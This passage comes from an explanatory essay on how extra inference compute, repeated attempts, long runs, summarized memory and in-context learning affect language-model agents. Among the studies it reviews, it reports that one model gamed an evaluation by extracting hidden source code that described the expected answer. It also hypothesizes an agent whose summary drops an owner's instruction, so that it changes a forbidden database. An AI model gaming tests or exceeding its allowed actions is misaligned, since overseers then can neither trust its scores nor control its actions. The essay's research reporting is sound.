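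The small model usually did better on easy and medium questions, especially when it had a large budget. The larger model usually did better on hard questions or with the smaller budget. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by how often the small model got them right in 2,048 attempts. None of the search methods they tried made meaningful progress on the hardest level.

This result depended on extra training as well as more inference time. Language models were poor at correcting themselves, so Snell and colleagues trained the small model to revise its answers. They also trained a second model to score individual steps. Even then, the small model revised about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, and the researchers had to use a vote or the scoring model to recover the correct ones. On easy questions, one search method became less accurate as its budget grew, apparently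 because it found wrong steps that the scoring model rated highly.

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICML conference in 2026 as *Think Deep, Think Fast*, examines a much stronger form of this limit by comparing ordinary chat models with reasoning models. The chat models included GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 to 72 billion weights. Most of the reasoning models were versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its R1 model. The tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming.

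Wang and colleagues let each chat model make up to 256 attempts at a question, and each reasoning model up to 100. They also tried having the models judge, revise or combine their answers. In mathematics and science, Llama-3.3-70B improved with extra attempts but didn't reach the accuracy of the reasoning model built on a Llama of the same size, even with at least ten times as much compute. When the researchers cut the reasoning model's chain of thought short, its accuracy fell toward that of the chat model. They call the accuracy at which the chat models level off a "reasoning floor".

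Wang and colleagues describe the plateau as a level that chat models can't escape however much compute they use, but an experiment with 256 attempts can't establish that. They also used no trained verifier, and they acknowledge that one might narrow the gap. The accuracy of a majority vote levels off even when coverage is still rising, as it did for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the plateau may come partly from the vote failing to pick correct answers that the model generated. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an ordinary chat model and a majority vote could replace training to reason.

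Extra attempts have less to add to models released since then. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced the SELF-POT benchmark in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* and used it to compare five inexpensive reasoning models with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger Anthropic model that answered only once. The inexpensive models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. Each had one, two or four times the token allowance of a single answer.

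With the doubled allowance, a model produced two answers, and a vote or the example tests supplied with a programming task chose between them. With the quadrupled allowance, it produced three answers and then chose one itself. In tasks that involve using apps or a computer's command line, actions can't always be undone, so the model drafted several plans and carried out only one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best of the five in every domain:

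| Domain | Opus 5.5 | Flash, one answer | Flash, best result with extra compute | Average change, doubled allowance | Average change, quadrupled allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60 tasks) | 57 | 46 | 52 | +0.7 points | +4.0 points |
| Programming (100 tasks) | 93 | 99 | 99 | +6.2 points | −8.6 points |
| Work in apps (160 tasks) | 148 | 78 | 82 | −4.2 points | −4.6 points |
| Command line (30 tasks) | 13 | 3 | 3 | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

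The averages cover all five inexpensive models, except on command-line tasks. Two of the models scored zero on those tasks with a single answer, and Yang and colleagues did not test them further. Opus would have scored 99 in programming, but its test environment lacked a software library.

Extra compute closed about half of Flash's gap in mathematics but hardly any of its gap in apps. With the quadrupled allowance, Flash cost 17.6 cents per mathematics problem at its peak price, while Opus cost 10.3 cents and solved more. At its half-price rate, Flash was slightly cheaper but still less accurate.

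The drop in programming came mostly from the selection step. The five models produced at least one correct program for 457 of 500 combinations of model and task, but submitted a correct one for only 376. Often the model submitted nothing because it had used up its allowance or failed to name a choice. When Yang and colleagues applied a simple check to the same programs, choosing whichever passed the most example tests, the number rose to 453.

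The results for apps are less informative, because the software or the model often failed before carrying out any plan. Some stage of the procedure failed in 159 of 160 runs for MiniMax and in 117 for GPT-OSS. But Flash completed 55 tasks instead of 78 when it paused every two steps to review its own work, so extra thinking can worsen results even when the model can use the procedure.

SELF-POT gives little evidence about much larger budgets. In mathematics and programming, four times the direct allowance was about 524,000 tokens, or less than three hours at 50 tokens a second. The 90-day run is more than 700 times as long. Three attempts are also too few to reveal a rare ability. The experiment shows that a few extra attempts don't raise Flash to Opus's level, but it didn't test what Flash could do with a hundred thousand attempts and a good verifier.

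### Whether training adds abilities or makes them likelier

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a reasoning model can solve only what its base model, the same model before reinforcement learning, could solve in a few hundred attempts. If so, reinforcement learning mainly saves compute, and the base model already had the ability. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

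The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion weights. One series of tests followed Qwen2.5-7B through training, using competition problems that it had not practiced on:

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
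|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the score for one attempt but lowered coverage by about five points. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes some of the reasoning the base model can already produce more likely, and loses some of the rest.

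Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' coverage. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including it. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They were able to judge the reasoning for six AIME problems that the base model rarely solved, and they found at least one correct chain of thought for five of them.

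Even that check is not easy. One of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. A second error of 100 cancels the first, so the final answer, 73, is right. The method is sound, so the example still supports the claim that the base model knew how to solve the problem, but it also shows how easily people checking for mistakes can miss one.

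Training did not always reduce coverage. On a set of easier problems, all six training methods that Yue and colleagues compared ended slightly above the base model at 256 attempts, one of them by 0.2 points. A version of Qwen trained instead on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts. So training can extend a small model's abilities, at least when a stronger model provides the examples.

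*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the broader conclusion. In its experiments, a model solved some problems after reinforcement learning that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Total coverage could still fall, because with continued training the model stopped solving other problems it had been able to solve. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in eight out of eight attempts, coverage on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

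But failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model lacked the ability. If it solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 and a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256. The base model might therefore have solved some of the newly solved problems with another batch of attempts. The rise in coverage from training on failed problems is harder to explain this way.

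*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides' results, based on how errors compound over a long solution, as in the swap puzzle. A model that gets each of 200 steps right 90% of the time completes the solution about once in 1.4 billion attempts, and needs about 980 million attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model needs only five attempts for the same chance. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it would not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts.

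This makes the dispute partly about what counts as a new ability. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a billion to one in seven, someone with unlimited samples and a perfect verifier could say that it only made the solution likelier, but for someone with three months of compute, it is a new ability. The experiments can't distinguish between these descriptions, because a few hundred attempts are too few to detect probabilities as small as one in a billion. They also don't cover the leading models of 2026, which have had far more reinforcement learning than the small models in these studies.

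*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra attempts help most on problems a model solves only occasionally, and that ordinary reinforcement learning can make the model unable to solve those problems. In tests on one family of models, a training method that protected the ability to solve such problems did better mainly because the model lost fewer of them. A user with a reliable verifier and enough compute for many attempts might therefore get better results from an earlier version of a model than from the version that scores best on a single attempt.

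## Whether one model keeps improving as its budget grows

A single long run has an advantage over repeated attempts because each step can use what earlier steps found. If a frozen model keeps making progress this way, three months could achieve far more than thousands of short tries, but the extra time is wasted if its score levels off after an hour.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this question in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026). It tested twelve models on seven benchmarks, most of them with far larger budgets than usual.

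### Runs of up to 100 million tokens

The main experiment tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) on five benchmarks, with a cap of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The researchers added earlier results from two hacking tests, which had caps of 50 and 100 million tokens and used a partly different set of models.

The scaffold was deliberately simple. It compacted the context window once the text passed 130,000 tokens. The model could keep working after submitting an answer, and could submit up to 999 times. The run ended if a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

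McFadyen and colleagues ran every task five times without feedback and five times with it. Without feedback, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the answer. With feedback, it reported whether the answer was right (or gave a partial score on the medical benchmark), and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer. The hacking tests always included feedback.

These caps count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, so a cap of 100 million tokens can't be compared directly with the 389 million that a model would write in the 90-day run. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens between tool calls, with an average of 65,000 tokens in its window, would use up 100 million tokens in about 1,500 calls. It would have written only 3 million of them, which takes less than 17 hours at 50 tokens a second. Even the largest budgets in the study were therefore probably closer to a day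 of work than to three months.

### Where the scores leveled off

The benefit of going beyond the usual budget varied greatly. The gains below are averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, because some budgets grew much more than others.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
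|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
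| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

Scores on TerminalBench and HealthBench both rose little, but for different reasons. The TerminalBench budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. On HealthBench, the models hardly improved even with more than 600 times the usual budget. They had no tools on that benchmark, and McFadyen and colleagues suggest the answers may depend mainly on what a model already knows. The scaffold or the grading may also have held the scores down.

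Programming may still need a lot of compute, despite the small gains in software. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Evaluators had usually been allowing most of that larger budget already. In the larger of the two hacking tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million or more.

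The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks in the table. The test had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems. The gain also varied a lot between models, and some of the problems may have been in the newer models' training data.

The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Under this rule, a score can never fall as the budget grows. Without feedback, the model can't identify the correct answer for the user, so the results are closer to coverage than to what a user would receive. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

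On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised its score by 25.2 points when the scaffold reported whether an answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. For open problems, this feedback is usually unavailable unless a proof checker or test suite can provide it.

Many runs also ended long before using up their budget. Even with feedback, 30% of the FrontierMath runs ended because the model kept giving equivalent wrong answers, and only 5% because it had used up its tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro the figures were 31% and 0.3%. These models had mostly run out of new answers, so a larger budget would have changed little. A scaffold that pushed them toward different approaches might have let the runs continue, and the researchers describe their results as a lower bound for that reason.

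### What newer models do with a large budget

A newer model can outscore its predecessor by solving tasks that the predecessor couldn't, by solving the same tasks more often, or by needing fewer tokens. To separate these effects, McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to solve a task if it did so in at least two independent runs, so that one lucky success wasn't enough.

Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks where the researchers could compare them. In hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, most of the improvement was on the harder tasks. Newer models also succeeded more consistently on five of the six benchmarks, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. But AISI says that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of individual tasks.

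On FrontierMath, later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets than Opus 4 and GPT-5 did. A similar pattern appeared in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped improving at a low level, while three later models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, leveled off only after it had completed most of the steps.

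This is good evidence that training affects how much time a model can use, since every model had the same scaffold and caps. It is weaker evidence that the older models could never have solved the harder tasks, since so few runs would usually miss a rare success.

The researchers also compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any found the answer. The ten short runs did much better on Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%) and on HealthBench (78% against 50%), but only slightly better on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Their advantage shrank with newer models, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. The comparison understates the practical value of long runs, because a user of the ten short runs would have to work out which one was right.

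AISI also found that one recent model's 80% time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. Twenty times the budget made the horizon six times as long, so each doubling of the horizon required about 3.2 times as many tokens. This is worse than the rate for a person, who needs twice as long for twice the work, but much better than Greenblatt's poorer rate, at which each doubling requires eight times the budget.

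This comes close to measuring the curve t(B) from the thought experiment, because only the budget changed. With an average of 65,000 tokens in the window, the 90-day run would use about 13 billion tokens, 260 times AISI's larger budget. If the same rate held, the model's horizon would reach about 110 hours, or nearly three work weeks. Extrapolating from AISI's figures for the best models, 2 hours and 14 hours, would give about 520 hours. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, and it starts from narrow puzzles that a program can score. But it shows that three months can still add a lot even when returns diminish steadily.

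### The same models without any reasoning

The curve starts at a budget of zero, where the model has to answer without writing any reasoning first. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues at Redwood Research and elsewhere tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, under this condition in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, using questions from 43 benchmarks.

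Without reasoning in writing, GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019, about half as fast as the horizon for agents that may reason in writing. The two trends separated after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues say this is because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a single pass through the network.

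Three minutes may be too low, because reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately. The human times are also uncertain. The researchers had measurements for some benchmarks but relied on another AI model's estimates for many.

The natural comparison is with GPT-5.5's horizon when it can reason, but METR had not published that figure as of May 2026. The closest substitute is its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR (2026) found that in one task the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

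Even the lower figure is about 226 times as long as three minutes. But written reasoning can't explain the whole difference, because METR's agents also had tools and worked on software tasks, while the test without reasoning covered many kinds of questions. The ratio also overstates the difference in difficulty, since Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones. Reasoning clearly helps a great deal, but we can't tell exactly how much from this comparison.

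### Agents and people with the same money

A model that keeps improving may still improve more slowly than a person. On RE-Bench, METR's 2024 collection of open-ended problems in machine-learning research, agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, according to a later METR study.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Joel Becker reports that agents' scores on RE-Bench kept rising as METR added more attempts, though he and his colleagues there had expected the scores to level off quickly. Scores within a single attempt usually did level off. But the agent can see its score on most of these problems while it works, so a scaffold could run many short attempts in sequence and keep the best. The plateau within a single attempt is therefore partly due to the scaffold.

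One reader replied that this method's returns should be logarithmic at best. If the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before.

Agents also tend to stop before using all the time they are given. Becker cites a benchmark that gives agents ten hours to train a language model further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several OpenAI coding models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

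In July 2026, METR proposed a way to express the comparison with people as a single number. An agent's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which it still achieves at least as much as people would with the same money. If A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and H(x) is the human score,

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which A(x) ≥ H(x)

METR measured how much human work it takes to make improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since 2024, contestants have set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most productive contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. It concluded that each 1% improvement now takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

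METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The money had to cover the model's tokens and its experiments, and a run could take five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4% improvement. The expenditure horizons were $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8.

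These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, which is more than METR spent. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so the extra money paid for much more than the model's thinking time. METR thinks a more economical scaffold would lower the cost without raising the best result much.

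The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best models and judged about 70% of them good enough to adopt. The favorite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its own timing logs. But most of the work was "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the program, most of which combined a few settings in different ways.

### The apple-picking model

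Even if an agent can achieve more than a person for $1,000, running it twice doesn't achieve twice as much. METR explains why by comparing the improvements still to be found to apples on a tree. An agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply, but soon none are left within its reach. A person picks more slowly but can climb to reach the higher ones.

A simple formula for the agent's total gain is

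A(x) = G · (1 − e^(−x/c))

where G is the total value of the apples within reach and c sets how quickly the agent picks them. Take G as 1.5%, the gain of Opus 4.8, and assume that c is $1,000. People gain 1% for every $2,500.

| Money spent | Agent's gain | Human gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| $1,000 | 0.95% | 0.40% |
| $2,000 | 1.30% | 0.80% |
| $3,650 | 1.46% | 1.46% |
| $10,000 | 1.50% | 4.00% |

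The agent is more than twice as productive as a person at $1,000 but far behind at $10,000. A second run that started from the improved program would find very little, because the first had already made the improvements within the agent's reach. METR also uses the model to predict that earlier work by agents should make a new agent look worse, while earlier work by people should not change how agents compare with people.

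The apple-picking model supports the critics on one point, since it implies that some ideas are out of a given language model's reach whatever the budget. But the reach grows with each new model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up, while the gains of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars. These gains level off more slowly than the formula above implies, so an agent's reach may have a less sharp limit than an apple picker's.

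The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR's study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. These models appear in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which reports 153 runs on a different version of the contest. In that version, the starting program scores 3,290 and the human record is 2,600, where lower is better. The table shows how much of that gap each model's best run had closed.

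| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed as much of the gap on the first day as it did in the following week, so its progress slowed considerably but did not stop. GPT-5.5's best run ended after about a day, so the table doesn't show what it would have done with a week. Each model's result is the best of several runs, so it overstates how well the model does in a typical run.

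Prime Intellect gives no comparison with human costs, so it isn't possible to calculate an expenditure horizon for the newer models. The measure may eventually stop working, because the two curves would never cross if an agent's returns diminished no faster than a person's. METR says that if this held across the whole field, it would amount to automated AI research by many companies' definitions.

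METR's closest result for Fable 5 comes from a study of people working with it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is a large difference in how much the two models help people, but it doesn't show how far Fable 5 would get alone.

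### Mistakes that add up over a long task

Long tasks might also be hard simply because they offer more chances to make a mistake. In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a model of this kind. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as measured in human working time. The chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

p(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

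where t is the length of the task and h is the half-life, which equals the 50% time horizon. With a half-life of two hours, an agent succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and one in sixteen eight-hour tasks. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of less than two minutes.

If this were the full explanation, a long run would be unlikely to succeed. Extra time would let an agent attempt longer tasks, but each additional hour of work would reduce its chance of success by the same proportion. The agent could compensate only by starting again.

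The data fit the half-life model only roughly. A constant half-life implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was about a fifth. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5. According to the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon*, its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes in METR's first estimate. The half-life model would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but it was 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 failed on more short tasks than the half-life model predicts for its 50% horizon, and its success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer.

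A half-life can summarize the average over many tasks without describing any one of them, as METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 suggest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, it would succeed in all six runs on about one task in 64 and fail in all six on another one in 64. In fact, each happened on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so its success depends much more on the particular task than on luck during the run.

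The model also assumes that a mistake is final, but an agent can often find and repair its mistakes. Suppose it repairs 90% of those that would otherwise be fatal. Fatal mistakes then become ten times rarer, so a half-life of two hours becomes 20 hours, and the chance of finishing an eight-hour task rises from 6% to 76%. If the agent repairs 99%, the chance is 97%. A small improvement in checking can greatly lengthen the horizon, and a larger budget gives the agent time to check. AISI's result, in which more tokens made one language model's horizon six times as long, would be hard to explain if every mistake were final.

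Checks along the way help even if the agent can't repair anything. An agent with a two-hour half-life that can tell only at the end of an eight-hour task whether it has succeeded needs 16 attempts on average, or 128 hours' worth of work. If it can instead test its work reliably every two hours and redo only the last stage, each of the four stages takes two attempts on average, for a total of 16 hours' worth. Agents can work on software for so long partly because tests catch many mistakes before later work depends on them. In a task without such tests, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, and Ord's model may be closer to the truth.

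### When more thinking makes the answer worse

More reasoning time can also lower accuracy. In their 2025 paper *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details. They designed these tasks to expose the problem, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary work.

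The AISI study found a similar problem in models released up to March 2026. McFadyen and colleagues compared ways of scoring the runs without feedback and found that on HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it. A model can run its code to see whether it works, but it had no comparable way to check its medical advice.

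The length of each stretch of reasoning may also matter. McFadyen and colleagues limited it to 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at about that length. Yet when the models could submit a series of answers, the total score on that benchmark kept rising far beyond 64,000 tokens. Several moderately long attempts that build on one another may therefore be a better use of time than one very long train of thought.

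A scaffold can reduce the loss by keeping every earlier answer and choosing among them at the end. In a small trial by McFadyen and colleagues, another language model chose the final answer, which recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. But in a three-month run on a question whose answer can't be checked, the model might produce the right answer in the first week and the user might still receive a different one.

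## Whether notes and long context can replace learning

A model with frozen weights can keep what it learns during a 90-day run only as text. Patel, Sutton and other critics think this is why it couldn't match a person who works on a problem for three months, since the person's brain changes as they work. Whether they are right depends on how much of learning's benefit a model can get by reading its own notes.

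### What happens when the window fills up

In compaction, the model summarizes its work when its context window is nearly full, then continues from the summary. In the version *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, the scaffold also copies the last few steps word for word into the new window.

*RECAP* (2026) explains that each new summary covers the previous summary and the work done since. A detail from the first day therefore has to survive every later round of summarization. A 90-day run with a million-token window would need 389 rounds. If each round keeps the detail with a probability of 99.9%, it has a 68% chance of surviving them all. At 99%, the chance is 2%.

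According to *Slipstream* (2026), agents also tend to compact long before the window is full, because models become less reliable as their context grows. AISI's scaffold compacted at 130,000 tokens. At that limit, the 90-day run would need about 3,000 rounds of compaction, and even a detail with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round would have only a 5% chance of lasting to the end.

Files avoid this gradual loss, because a saved file stays the same until someone changes it. If there are too many files to reread, the scaffold can search them and copy matching passages into the window, which is called retrieval. But this only works if something in the current window prompts a search. Otherwise, even a complete record of a failed experiment is useless.

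Passing work to another agent causes a similar loss, because the new agent starts with an empty context window and has only its instructions and the shared files to work from.

Suppose an agent is trying to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. After several hours, it compacts its history to "The code that retries failed payments causes the double charges. Next step: rewrite it." This looks like a sensible summary, but it could cause several problems:

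| Full history | Summary | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A longer time limit didn't help, and it broke refunds | Leaves this out | The agent tries the longer time limit again |
| The retry code is the main suspect, but the agent has tested only one type of card | Treats the suspicion as a fact | The agent rewrites code that works and stops looking for the real cause |
| The owner said not to change the database | Leaves this out | The agent changes the database |

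If one summary records a guess as a fact, the next will probably do the same. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) therefore proposes checking every entry in a new summary and deleting conclusions that came from neither the environment nor the agent's existing memory.

### How much a summary loses

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from summarizing an agent's history on 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway and had another model compress its history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with only as many further actions as the successful run had used.

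Across the twelve models that wrote summaries, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. With the best summaries, written by Claude Opus 5, it finished 68.5%. The drop from 100% probably overstates the harm from summarizing, because some of the new attempts would have failed or needed a few more actions even with the full history.

The results differed sharply between web research and software:

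| Point where the run stopped | Web research, with summary | Software, with summary | Software, with saved code but no summary | Software, starting over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| Halfway | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| Three quarters | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

In web research, nearly everything the agent has found is in its context, so more can be lost if an interruption comes later. In software, much of the progress is in the code. An agent that remembered nothing of the first three quarters of the work still finished 71.9% of the tasks from the code alone. Notes therefore substitute better for memory in work that leaves a usable product at every stage.

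Chen and colleagues also examined the failures. When a summary had left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Summaries presented a guess as fact more often in runs that ended early with a wrong result than in runs that ran out of actions.

These experiments compacted fairly short histories only once. In the software tasks, the histories averaged 2,300 to 5,500 tokens, depending on where the run stopped. The results show which kinds of information are easily lost, but not how much would remain after hundreds of compactions.

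### Learning from context and from changed weights

A model's next token depends on its weights and on the text in its window. Researchers write this as

π_θ(output | c)

where π is the model's behavior, θ its weights and c its context. Experience can affect later behavior by changing either one. Changing c is called in-context learning. It works immediately, but it takes up room in the window, and the effect disappears when the text does. Changing θ takes more computation and usually many examples, but the result lasts without taking up any room.

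In some experiments, weight updates produced shallower learning than in-context learning did. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, taught Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts that were absent from its earlier training. In one test, the facts linked the names of fictional celebrities to descriptions, such as the director of a made-up film. The model saw each name before its description, then had to pick the right name when given a description.

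When the facts were in its context, the model got nearly all of these questions right. After fine-tuning (further training of its weights) on the same facts, it got almost none right. The training had made the model likely to produce the description after the name, but not the name after the description.

The remedy was to combine the two methods. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the facts in context and write down what followed from them, including the reversed versions. Fine-tuning on this larger set worked about as well as keeping the facts in context. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) similarly uses a model to expand small collections of documents into more varied training text. A system could therefore draw conclusions from its experience and then train on them.

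In-context learning also had limits, and was hardly better than fine-tuning when the model had to infer every test answer from a single fact about a new category. For the largest sets of facts, the researchers put only about an eighth of the documents in the context window, because longer contexts confused the model.

### Learning from a series of tasks

Remembering facts is only part of learning on the job. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents improved over a series of related tasks, such as repairs to one codebase. The agents used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and made 16 attempts at each new task. The researchers scored those attempts before the agents could learn from them.

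They compared four conditions. The agent either learned nothing, updated its weights through reinforcement learning, kept earlier successful attempts in its context, or did both:

| Condition | Code repairs (22 tasks) | Work in apps (21) | Simulated laboratory (22) | Database repairs (44) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weight updates | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
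| Earlier successes in context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Text alone produced about 90% of the improvement the agent achieved with both methods. For example, the agent stopped looking up how the apps worked because its earlier attempts already contained the answer. This is strong evidence that a frozen model can learn some things on the job.

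But the agent also learned to skip useful checks. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. Adding weight updates restored much of this checking, apparently because the training rewarded attempts that succeeded. Weight updates didn't always help. Another training method, in which the model learned from a version of itself that had seen extra information, reduced the average to 27.1%, below the average without learning.

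The best method for choosing what to keep saved early successes until their share of the context window was full and then saved nothing more, so it can't continue for months. Replacing old attempts with new ones did slightly worse on average. The longest series had only 44 tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether weight updates would overtake saved text after thousands of tasks.

Writing better notes may not help much while the original history still fits in the context window. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents scored 0.469 without earlier experience, 0.585 when they kept their past work and feedback, and 0.582 when they could also maintain a collection of written skills. Such a collection might matter more once the history is too long to keep.

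The source of the notes matters too. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports tests of frozen agents on 97 tasks that required knowledge they lacked. Agents with a memory of their own experience generally did better than those with no memory, but worse than those that received instruction. A model working alone for three months would have only its own experience and whatever it could look up.

### Unfamiliar games

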